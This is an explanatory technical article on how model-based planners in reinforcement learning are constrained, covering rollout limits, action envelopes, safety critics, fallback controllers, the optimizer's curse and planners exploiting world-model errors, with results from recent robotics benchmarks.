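# Constraining model-based planning: bounded rollouts, action envelopes, safety critics and fallback controllers

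## The planning loop and the four constraints on it

In model-based planning, a program controls a system by predicting the outcomes of several possible action sequences and carrying out the one whose predicted outcome is best. The predictions come from a world model, a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The planner is the search procedure that compares the sequences and picks one.

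A learned world model makes errors, and a planner searching for the best predicted outcome tends to find them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, observes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, a problem known as model exploitation. Engineers constrain planners in four main ways. They limit how far ahead and how widely the planner searches. They restrict it to an action envelope, the set of actions permitted in a given state. They add a safety critic, a learned function that predicts whether a state or action will lead to a constraint violation. They also keep a conservative fallback controller ready to take over when the planner looks unreliable.

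### States, rewards and the discount factor

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from the consequences of their actions. Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state (for a robot arm, the angles and speeds of its joints), the agent takes an action (a set of motor torques) and receives a reward, a number that rates the immediate result. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all future rewards, each weighted by a power of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

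G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting favours plans that reach a reward sooner. In an example from Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the agent earns a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. The discounted reward is 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Murphy also interprets γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, which gives an expected length of about 1/(1−γ) steps.

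The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. For γ = 0.95 it is 20 steps, or two seconds if a step lasts a tenth of a second. Later rewards still have some influence, since a reward 20 steps away has a weight of 0.36 and the first 20 steps carry only 64% of the total weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon" and defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that carry half the total weight, which for γ = 0.95 is between 13 and 14.

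Rollout length is the number of steps the planner runs the world model forward before it stops or replans. It is a property of the search, and is often much shorter than the effective horizon, which is a property of the objective. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a 10-step rollout covers less than a tenth of the weight in the objective. Many planners account for the remaining steps with a learned estimate of the expected return from the last predicted state onwards.

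### Why a limit differs from a penalty

A constraint violation is an event that the designer has forbidden, such as a collision or a battery charge below the reserve. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual formalism, the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost signal to the reward. The agent must maximise expected return while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit d. If each violation has a cost of 1 and future costs are not discounted, d = 0.01 permits an average of one violation per hundred episodes. A designer may instead set a stricter requirement, such as a cap on the probability of any violation or a rule that the state must never leave a safe set.

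The simpler approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Bista objects that an agent facing a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose the collision if it expects enough reward elsewhere. Suppose a safe route earns 40 and a short cut earns 45 with a 3% risk of collision. The expected penalty is 3, so the short cut scores 42 and the planner takes it. A penalty of −1,000 would reverse that choice, but the planner would still take a short cut with a 0.1% risk, and whether that is acceptable depends on a risk limit that nobody has specified. A 1% limit on collision risk would exclude the 3% short cut however much it earned.

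Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue generally against using fixed penalties to train neural networks. In one of their examples, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and 90 degrees, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees, where the sine just meets the limit. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos x + c·sin x. For every c below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, where the sine is twice the limit. For every c above 1, it is at 0 degrees, which respects the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no coefficient yields 30 degrees. Even where a suitable coefficient exists, finding it takes trial and error. It took seven full training runs in one of their cases, where at least half of a network's weights had to be zero.

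Results in reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple constrained problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards can produce the best policy. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites a 2020 result by Csaba Szepesvári that folding the constraint into one reward does not work in general. One reason is that an ordinary decision problem has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state, whereas the best policy under a constraint may have to mix two behaviours.

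A common remedy is to adjust the penalty automatically. The Lagrangian method raises the penalty coefficient while the cost is over the limit and lowers it while the cost is under. Ramirez and colleagues use it as their example of a constrained method, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that its classical form can also miss the best policy. They fix this by making the coefficient part of the state. Ramirez and colleagues object to penalties only for non-negotiable requirements and accept them for soft preferences.

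A planner can apply a limit more directly than a training procedure can, by discarding every candidate plan with a predicted violation and ranking the rest. The limit is then only as reliable as the predictions, and it also depends on which states count as safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. A check on present violations alone would pass that state because the car has violated nothing yet, but the car will hit the wall in about 14 milliseconds and no braking can prevent it.

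### One cycle of model predictive control

Most of the planners in question run a loop called model predictive control. One cycle goes as follows.

1. The controller reads its sensors, for example a camera.
2. An encoder turns the image into a latent, a compact numerical code.
3. The planner samples a batch of candidate action sequences, each H steps long.
4. For each candidate, the world model predicts the next latent from the current latent and the first action, then takes its own prediction as the input for the second action, and so on to step H. The resulting sequence of predicted states is a rollout.
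5. The planner scores each rollout, either by adding up predicted rewards or by measuring how close the last predicted latent comes to the latent of a goal image. It may then sample again near the best candidates.
6. The controller executes the first action of the chosen plan, or the first few.
7. It reads its sensors again and starts over.

Replanning corrects a good deal of error because each cycle starts from a fresh observation. Within a cycle, though, the planner commits to a fixed sequence of actions without accounting for what it will observe along the way. Murphy gives a small example in which this leads to a worse choice. Going up leads at random to one of two states. Each state has two possible moves, one earning 30 and the other nothing, and the move that earns 30 differs between the states. Going down earns a certain 20. Any fixed plan that starts with "up" has an expected reward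 of 15, so the planner goes down. An agent that planned to observe its state before choosing the second move would go up and earn 30 every time.

Latents make the loop practical, because predicting a short code takes far less compute than predicting an image. They also limit what the planner can take into account. Murphy notes that a model of limited capacity may learn to predict the background of an image and neglect small moving objects, since the background accounts for more of the error. Wang and colleagues add that two situations may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a detail that determines which choice is safe. If the latent omits a hazard, every later calculation based only on the latent, including a safety critic's, will omit it too.

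### The cross-entropy method

The simplest way to carry out steps 3 to 5 is random shooting, which draws many random action sequences, scores them and takes the best. The cross-entropy method (CEM), the standard sampler for learned world models, repeats this search over several rounds. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes a typical version. The planner starts with a normal distribution over action sequences. It draws N sequences, rolls each one out and keeps the K with the lowest cost. It then replaces the distribution's mean and covariance with those of the K sequences it kept, and draws again. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the final mean as the plan.

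*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the settings for DINO-WM, a world model that works on image features, in a task where a simulated pusher must move a T-shaped block into position. Each plan has 25 actions of two numbers each. CEM draws 300 plans, keeps 30 and repeats this 30 times, for a total of 9,000 rollouts. The controller then executes the plan and replans, with at most three rounds of planning per task. The planners in *world2vec* (2026) search less and observe the environment more often. They use six CEM iterations, plan 8 to 25 model steps ahead (about half a second to a second) and execute one step before planning again.

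Murphy classes model predictive path integral control (MPPI) as a version of CEM. MPPI starts each search from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step. It averages all the samples, with weights that fall exponentially as the cost rises, instead of keeping only the top K.

The way the sampler draws candidate actions can greatly affect how often planning fails. DINO-WM's predictor takes actions in blocks of five, but its original planner sampled all five independently, so they largely cancelled out and the average push in a block was weak. Yin and colleagues instead sampled one action per block and held it for all five steps. Across three world models and three tasks, with the models and the number of rollouts unchanged, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. This suggests that at least 55% of the original failures (38% at the lower end of the statistical margin) came from the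 search rather than the world model. A failed plan alone is therefore weak evidence that the model was wrong.

### Chance and ignorance

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. In Bista's example, a robot on a grid is commanded to move right and does so 80% of the time, but it slips up 10% of the time and down 10% of the time. More data would not reduce this uncertainty, because even a perfect model would predict the same odds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If the robot has never driven over a wet patch of floor, the model's prediction there is unreliable, and a few trips across the patch would improve it.

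A single forecast can hide whether uncertainty comes from the environment or from gaps in what the model has learned. Suppose two separately trained models each give a robot a 50% chance of slipping. They agree, and the uncertainty comes from the floor. Now suppose one predicts that the robot will certainly slip and the other that it will certainly grip. The average forecast is still 50%, but at least one model is wrong, and their disagreement is a sign that their training left gaps. A planner can weigh the odds against a risk limit in the first case. In the second, the odds are unreliable, so the planner should avoid the region, gather data or hand over control.

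### Where the constraints act

Limits on rollouts and search apply during the search, at steps 3 to 5. They set how many steps the world model predicts ahead, how many candidates the planner draws and how far those candidates may differ from familiar actions. Short rollouts were first used to reduce prediction errors rather than to improve safety. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Michael Janner and colleagues trained policies on short predicted sequences that branched off from real states, because errors build up when a model uses its own predictions as input.

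The other three constraints came from work on safety. An action envelope removes or alters forbidden candidate actions before the planner scores them. The idea is familiar from aircraft, where flight envelope protection keeps the pilot's commands within what the airframe can withstand. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted a related idea called shields, for which Bista cites work from 2018. A safety critic evaluates the predicted states and actions in each rollout. It grew out of constrained reinforcement learning, where a cost critic estimates future cost just as a value function estimates future reward.

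A fallback controller acts after the search, between the planner and the motors. The idea comes from control engineering, where designers pair a complex controller they cannot fully verify with a simpler one they can, as in the Simplex architecture. In the general scheme of Hobbs and colleagues, a monitor checks the state and the proposed command, passes safe commands through unchanged, and replaces or modifies the others. Any component that checks and corrects proposed actions in this way is a safety filter. An envelope or a safety critic can serve as one if the designer places it after the search instead of within it.

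Each constraint's place in the planning loop determines how much it depends on the world model. At step 15 of a rollout, a safety critic judges a predicted state, so if the prediction is wrong, it may approve a plan that ends in a collision. An action envelope has the same problem at later steps of a plan, but not at the first, where the controller has a real observation. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that works without assumptions about how the main controller works, so an error in the planner's world model does not by itself disable it. But the monitor needs its own model of how the machine moves, and they warn that its guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from that model.

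## How a planner exploits errors in its world model

A world model that is accurate on average can still lead a planner to bad plans, because the planner executes the candidate with the best predicted outcome. A candidate can rank first because it is good or because the model has overestimated how well it will turn out. Searching for the best prediction therefore favours overestimated candidates, even when the model's errors have no overall bias.

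### The selection effect

The predicted cost of an action sequence a is its true cost plus an error:

ĉ(a) = c(a) + ε(a)

Suppose 100 candidate plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 100 errors averages about −2.5, so the planner picks a plan with a predicted cost of about 7.5 and a true cost of 10. With 1,000 candidates, the lowest error averages about −3.2, so the predicted cost drops to about 6.8 while the true cost remains 10.

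The effect does more damage when a better plan is available. If one plan with a true cost of 8 is added to 99 plans that cost 10, with the same errors, the planner picks the better plan about 32% of the time. With 999 plans that cost 10, it does so only about 12% of the time, because there are more chances for an error to make one of them look better than the plan that costs 8. If the standard deviation of the errors were 0.1 instead of 1, the planner would pick the better plan almost every time in both cases. The harm depends on how large the errors are compared with the true differences between candidates.

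In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in decision analysis as the optimizer's curse. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* confirms that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. *SAFER* (2026), which presents a planner for autonomous driving, applies the result to world models. It also proves that the loss from a wrong choice cannot exceed the combined size of the model's errors on the best candidate and the chosen one. Greater accuracy on the other candidates does not lower that limit, and the training data typically do not cover the chosen candidate.

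*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rougher formula for the overestimate, σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and N is the number of candidates. The result is 3.0σ for 100 candidates and 3.7σ for 1,000. These calculations assume that the candidates are fixed in advance and that the errors are unrelated to the true costs. Neither assumption holds for CEM, because each new batch of candidates depends on how the last one scored.

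Jia and colleagues therefore tested the effect directly. For each of 168 tasks in Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, they took up to 30 action sequences from demonstrations of similar movements and executed them all. A single sequence worked in 45% of tasks, and at least one of 30 worked in 95%. When they used the world model DINO-WM to choose the sequence, they solved 45% of tasks with one candidate, 54% with five and 50% with 30. When they applied the same cost function to the images that the simulator actually reached, instead of to the model's predictions, choosing among 30 solved 80%, so the cost function was not at fault.

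Model error does not explain every failure, as the sampling results of Yin and colleagues indicated. To separate the causes, Jia and colleagues scored a known solution to each failed task with the planner's own cost function. In 29 of 34 failures on PushT, the task with the T-shaped block, DINO-WM gave the known solution a lower cost than any candidate CEM had tried, so the planner would have chosen it if CEM had sampled it. This happened in none of the 67 Metaworld failures.

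With a search four times larger, successes in PushT rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. In Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks but the real cost in only 48, and successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second world model, JEPA-WM, successes in Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, though a difference of that size could be chance.

### Plans that get worse as the search continues

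Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, compare planning with a known weakness of image classifiers. A program that adjusts an image until a classifier labels it a cat with high confidence may produce a mosaic of coloured blocks. They ask whether a planner that adjusts actions until a model predicts success produces something similar.

Their test runs CEM once on each problem and executes its current plan after every iteration, always from the same starting state. Each run has 30 iterations of 300 candidates. For every plan, they record the cost the model predicts and the true cost, which is the same formula applied to the image the simulator reaches. They call a plan genuine if it reaches the goal when executed, and adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't.

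In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. With the world model DINO-WM, the success rate over 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 search iterations and fell to 39% after 30. Extending the search to 60 iterations lowered it to 28%. The predicted cost fell throughout. With another world model, LeWM, the declines were smaller, from 68% to 64% in Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% in TwoRoom, another navigation task.

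The researchers also measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. On Wall, 85% did at iteration 10, but only 44% at iteration 20. This is consistent with selection narrowing the range of candidates. Early candidates differ widely, so their predicted differences mostly reflect true ones. Later candidates are more alike, so the planner increasingly ranks them by the model's errors.

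To summarise the damage, Tian and colleagues define the adversarial rate:

adversarial rate = problems that some iteration solves but the final plan fails ÷ problems that some iteration solves

On Wall, CEM found a working plan for 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed on 64 of them (52%). This measure may overstate the problem a little, because an early plan that reaches the goal by luck counts as a success. But on all 61 Wall problems where the researchers could compare the working plan with the failing final plan, the final plan had the lower predicted cost, so the search had replaced a working plan with one that was better only in the model's predictions.

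The test covered thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner (CEM or MPPI). In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

### Simple remedies

One obvious fix is to clip every sampled action to the range found in the training data, a basic action envelope. On Wall, this raised success from 39% to 52% and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. However, it reduced success to 61% on Cube and 70% on TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions were out of range before clipping. The failing plans there consisted mostly of ordinary actions in combinations that the model mispredicted, and limiting individual actions cannot exclude such combinations.

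Out-of-range actions can still be the main cause of failure for some planners. Yin and colleagues studied NG, a planner that executes the single best-scoring candidate, whereas CEM executes the average of its best candidates. When they made NG hold each sampled action for five steps, its successes on PushT fell from 52 to 34 out of 96. In the 24 tasks they examined closely, 35% of the five-step movements left the training range, and the median true cost was four times the predicted one. When CEM held actions in the same way, under 1% of movements left the range, and the true and predicted costs nearly matched. Averaging many good candidates removes some of the extremes that a single candidate may have.

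Stopping the search early recovers part of the loss. Tian and colleagues chose the stopping point on a separate set of problems, which gave success rates of 56% on Wall and 68% on Cube but no improvement on TwoRoom. No single stopping point suits every problem. On Wall, the planner solved 82% of the problems at some iteration, but no more than 56% at any single iteration. Widening the search to three times as many candidates per iteration raised success on Wall only to 45%, an increase that could be due to chance.

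Novelty scores, which measure how unlike the training data a predicted state is, could not reliably identify the failing plans. Each score was tested on how well it separated plans that still worked from plans that had turned adversarial, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of several other scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. The scores do poorly because the planner has already selected plans whose predicted outcome looks like a normal arrival at the goal. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be.

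An ensemble penalty did better, bringing success on Wall to 61%. The researchers retrained the predictor four times and added a penalty wherever the five versions disagreed. Ensemble disagreement can also serve as an alarm during operation, though that use has its own difficulties.

Replanning hides much of the problem. Under the standard settings for Wall, the planner stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the decline begins, and gets a second attempt from wherever the first one ended. CEM solved 88% of problems this way, although its first plan solved only 54%. On Cube, CEM solved just 70% even with replanning. A second attempt also helps only if the first has done no lasting harm, so an agent that stops on the wrong side of a wall can try again, but a vehicle that has crashed into it may not be able to.

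### The round-trip check

The most effective repair that Tian and colleagues tested compares a plan with its own prediction. Their world models predict one latent for every block of five actions. The researchers trained a small network on real data to take two consecutive latents and estimate the sum of the five actions between them. During planning, the network reads these sums back from the predicted latents of each candidate. The average squared difference between the sums it reads and the sums in the plan is the residual r(a), and the planner adds it to the cost:

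c̃(a) = ĉ(a) + λ·r(a)

The weight λ changes with each iteration to keep the two terms on a comparable scale. Suppose an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a residual of 0.5, while a genuine plan has a predicted cost of 0.3 and a residual of 0.1. The genuine plan has the lower total once λ exceeds 0.5. The check can therefore work without reliably recognising bad plans, as long as it raises their totals above those of genuine plans.

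The network estimates the sum of the five actions in a block because two latents do not contain enough information to recover the individual actions. Many different blocks lead from one position to the same next position. On TwoRoom, a network could predict the sum almost perfectly, but its predictions of the individual actions were no better than guessing their average. On Wall, the check reached 76% when it compared sums and 64% when it compared individual actions.

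The check increased planning time by between 0.2% and 3.1%. The table gives each planner's adversarial rate and the success of its final plan with and without the check, in both cases without replanning. For MPPI, the adversarial rate is for its average plan, and the success figures are for the sampled plan it normally executes.

| World model | Task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Lost by the final plan | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
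|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 71% | 75% |
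| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check helped most where the adversarial rate was high. None of the six planners with low rates improved significantly, and several did worse. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the adversarial rate first, on about 50 problems, and not adding the check to planners with low rates. Measuring the rate requires executing plans that may fail, so in practice it needs a simulator or a test site where failures do no harm.

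The gain on Reacher, a two-jointed arm, was small, probably because the torques on its joints do not simply add up over a block. Success on Wall with the check fell from 76% to 65% when the search ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, though CEM alone fell to 28%.

### The mislabelled data behind the Wall failures

The high rates for DINO-WM on Wall come from incorrect position labels in the released training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the labels it moves only one. The model learned both rates and predicted only half the actual change in position. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected labels, success rose from 39% to 82% and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the original labels made little difference.

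A data error therefore partly explains the study's most dramatic result, and the effect may be much smaller in a model trained on clean data. But the model's validation loss, its average error on held-out data, was normal, and an ordinary search found the flaw within a dozen iterations without anyone looking for it. Three of the seven planners with high rates also ran on Cube and Reacher, where the researchers report no such error.

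A lower validation loss is not a reliable sign of safety either. Recomputing some internal statistics of the TwoRoom model lowered its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

Jia and colleagues reach a different diagnosis for Wall. In 19 of 25 failures with DINO-WM, the model assigned a lower cost to a scripted path through the door than to any of CEM's final candidates, which suggests that the search was at fault. Both findings can be true, because a model may rank a bad plan above the good ones CEM tried and still rank a path CEM never tried above them all.

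### Why an imperfect model always misranks some policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a designer could avoid the problem by building a model that is wrong in harmless ways. It considers policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each state. The value J of a policy is its expected discounted return. Two transition models, T for the real environment and T′ for the learned one, are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

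J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In reality π is better, but under the learned model π′ is. The paper calls such a reversal a value inversion.

The theorem excludes two uninteresting cases: pairs in which either model gives every policy the same value, and pairs that rank all policies in the same order. Every other pair is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set. A set is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains all policies with slightly different action probabilities.

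The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect its value under each model. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, p and q. Its real value rises by 3 per unit of p and 1 per unit of q, but its value under the learned model rises by 1 per unit of p and 3 per unit of q. Raising p by 0.01 and lowering q by 0.02 changes the real value by 0.03 − 0.02 = +0.01 and the predicted value by 0.01 − 0.06 = −0.05. The old and new policies therefore form an inversion, because the change improves the real value but lowers the predicted one. A change like this exists wherever the directions of steepest improvement under the two models differ.

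The only exception is when the two directions match everywhere in the open set. With finitely many states and actions, value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. For functions of this kind, if the directions match over even a small region, they match over the entire space of policies. The two models would then rank all policies identically, which is one of the excluded cases.

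Restricting the planner to good policies does not prevent inversions, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the optimum. It covers the set of nearly deterministic policies too.

The result covers only finite sets of states and actions, whereas robots' states and actions and the latent states of learned models are usually continuous. It also does not guarantee an inversion within a finite set of policies. In one of the paper's examples, one policy earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing and a third always falls between them, so no transition model can change their order. A planner that compares 9,000 action sequences also works with a finite set, so the theorem does not guarantee an inversion there either. The theorem proves that inversions exist but not that a search will find one, which is consistent with the six planners rarely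 losing a working plan.

An inversion may also be too small to matter. The paper therefore defines a graded version that counts only pairs whose values differ by more than a chosen amount under both models. It proves that no such inversions occur when the effective horizon is short enough.

### Retraining on the planner's own trajectories

When a planner keeps finding actions that the model mispredicts, one response is to train the model on what those actions really do. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tests this with a planner that starts from a random action sequence and adjusts it step by step to lower the predicted cost. The method takes the start and end of an expert trajectory, plans a route between them, executes the plan in a simulator and adds the resulting states to the training data. It then trains the model further and repeats these steps.

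With replanning, retraining left success unchanged at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall, but raised it from 68% to 88% on PointMaze, where a ball must cross a maze. When CEM planned with the retrained models and executed a single plan, success rose from 78% to 90% on PushT but fell from 90% to 62% on PointMaze. The new data came from the gradient-based planner, which may explain why they did not consistently help CEM.

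On PushT, the original model predicted the planner's trajectories less accurately than the expert ones. Retraining removed this gap, as intended, but the gradient-based planner succeeded no more often. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Training optimizes a model to match recorded futures one at a time, but planning depends on correctly ranking alternative action sequences, most of which have never been executed.

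A learned cost function can also be less accurate on predicted states than on real ones. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) trained one on pairs of real images and applied it to predicted states, as a planner would. With one released world model, the cost function's average error rose by 74%, from 10.4 to 18.0 frames. Training on both real and predicted states cut the increase to 11%. With a second, more accurate world model, the increase was only 3% even without that change, so a test on that model alone would have missed the problem.

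In *Closing the Train-Test Gap*, adversarial training worked better than retraining on planned trajectories. For each example in the existing data, the method looks for a small change to the latent and the action that most increases the prediction error, then trains the model to predict the original outcome despite the change. This needs no simulator, and it makes the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions, so there are fewer isolated low points where the planner can get stuck. With replanning, the gradient-based planner's success rose from 76% to 92% on PushT, from 68% to 98% on PointMaze and from 80% to 96% on Wall.

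## Limits on rollout length and search

Better training reduces a world model's errors but does not remove them, so designers also limit how heavily each plan relies on the model. They most often do this by keeping rollouts short, because errors compound when a model takes its own predictions as input. But a short rollout may end before the plan reaches its goal or before an avoidable hazard appears in the prediction. Researchers disagree about how long a rollout needs to be.

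### Depth, branching, candidates and iterations

A designer can cap the search's depth, branching factor, number of candidates, or number of iterations. Depth is the rollout length, and the branching factor is the number of actions a tree search tries from each state. The caps on candidates and iterations apply to samplers such as CEM.

In a tree search, the number of action sequences grows exponentially with depth. With ten actions per state, a five-step search covers 100,000 sequences and a ten-step search covers ten billion. Trying only the five most promising actions in each state cuts the ten-step search to just under ten million. CEM has no branching factor because it samples whole action sequences, so the number of predictions per plan is the product of the number of candidates, the number of iterations and the rollout length. With the DINO-WM settings of 300 candidates and 30 iterations,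 rollouts of five model steps take 45,000 predictions per plan.

Limiting the number of candidates and iterations weakens the selection effect, since a smaller search finds fewer overestimated plans. Tian and colleagues found that success falls on some tasks when CEM runs more iterations. But a small search also misses good plans unless something else supplies good candidates.

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) used a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, to propose eight action sequences at each step. A world model then chose the sequence whose predicted states came closest to a nearby target from an expert demonstration. Success across sixteen simulated tasks rose from 65% to 77%. When they varied the number of proposals on seven of the tasks, success peaked at sixteen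 proposals, whereas CEM typically scores hundreds or thousands of candidates. On tasks with new objects or motions, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, which cannot choose a good plan if the network never proposes one.

### How errors grow with rollout length

Suppose the model's prediction for a single step is never off by more than ε. After one step, the predicted state is at most ε from the real one. At the second step the model adds a new error of up to ε, and it also starts from a slightly wrong state. The effect of that wrong start depends on the system. If the real dynamics stretch the distance between two nearby states by at most a factor L per step, the error e(n) after n steps satisfies

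e(n+1) ≤ L·e(n) + ε

Starting from e(0) = 0, the limit is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. The sum of this series is

e(n) ≤ ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the error is at most 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. If L is 1, the errors add up to at most 0.1 after 10 steps and 0.5 after 50. This growth is known as compounding error. If L is 0.9, the system damps its own disturbances and the error never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout. *AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls L the local dynamics sensitivity. It can change from moment to moment within a task.

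When L is above 1, reducing the model's one-step error extends the usable rollout less than proportionally. With L = 1.1, a model with a tenth of the one-step error reaches the same limit of 0.16 after about 30 steps instead of 10.

The formula gives a worst case, and it holds only if ε also covers the predicted states, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Real errors can grow much more slowly. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* compared a world model's predictions in TwoRoom with the assumption that nothing moves. The model's error was 7% of that assumption's error after 5 environment steps and 19% after 75. This measure is lenient at long range, where assuming that nothing moves is a poor guess, but the predictions did not suddenly collapse.

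The design of the network also affects how far predictions drift during a rollout. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) trained models of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With an ordinary network, the predicted states grew out of control after about ten steps. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, kept them bounded. The model predicts the change from one state to the next, and the rescaling limits the size of each change, so a prediction's distance from the starting state can grow at most in proportion to the number of steps.

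### Short rollouts from real states

The best-known method with short rollouts is model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced. MBPO does not search for a plan at each step. It uses the world model to generate training data for a policy, in a loop:

1. Train an ensemble of models on all the real data so far.
2. Take a step in the real environment with the current policy and store the result.
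3. Pick stored real states at random. From each one, run the model for k steps under the current policy, with a randomly chosen member of the ensemble predicting each step.
4. Update the policy on the predicted data, 20 to 40 times for each real step.
5. Return to step 2, and periodically to step 1.

Janner and colleagues call these rollouts "branched" because they branch off from real experience, not because they form a tree. Since rollouts can start anywhere in a task, a model that is reliable for only a few steps can still generate data about the late stages of a thousand-step task.

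Their analysis limits how far the policy's real return, η, can fall short of its return under the branched scheme, η_branch:

η ≥ η_branch − 2r_max·[γ^(k+1)·ε_π/(1−γ)² + γ^k·ε_π/(1−γ) + k·ε_m/(1−γ)]

Here r_max is the largest reward, ε_π is the policy shift (how much the current policy differs from the one that collected the data) and ε_m is the model's error under the current policy. Both ε_π and ε_m are total variation distances, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The first two terms add up to γ^k·ε_π/(1−γ)², which shrinks as k grows because a longer rollout reflects more of the current policy's behaviour and less of the old policy's. The last term grows with k because every predicted step adds model error.

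With γ = 0.9, a policy shift of 0.1 and a model error of 0.05, the expression in brackets simplifies to 10·0.9^k + 0.5k. It falls from 10 at k = 0 to its minimum of 8.28 at k = 7, then rises to 11.2 at k = 20, so the best rollout length is 7. With a model error of 0.11, it rises from 10 at k = 0 to 10.1 at k = 1 and keeps rising, so it is best not to use the model. In general, the first predicted step changes the expression by (ε_m − ε_π)/(1−γ), so using the model improves the bound only when the model error is smaller than the policy shift.

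An earlier form of the bound in the same paper always gives a best rollout length of 0. It takes the model's error under the old policy and adds twice the policy shift to allow for the change of policy, so the total always exceeds the policy shift. Janner and colleagues then measured how much the error actually grew as the policy changed. It grew less for models trained on more data, so they replaced the pessimistic allowance with an estimate of the error under the current policy.

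The bound is useful for how it changes with k, but its value is too loose to be informative here. At k = 7 in the example, it allows a shortfall of 16.6 times r_max. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, no policy can earn more than 10 times r_max in total, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible shortfall.

MBPO needed 300,000 environment steps on a simulated four-legged robot to match the performance that a standard method without a world model reached in 3 million. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, MBPO performed best when the rollout length rose from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively.

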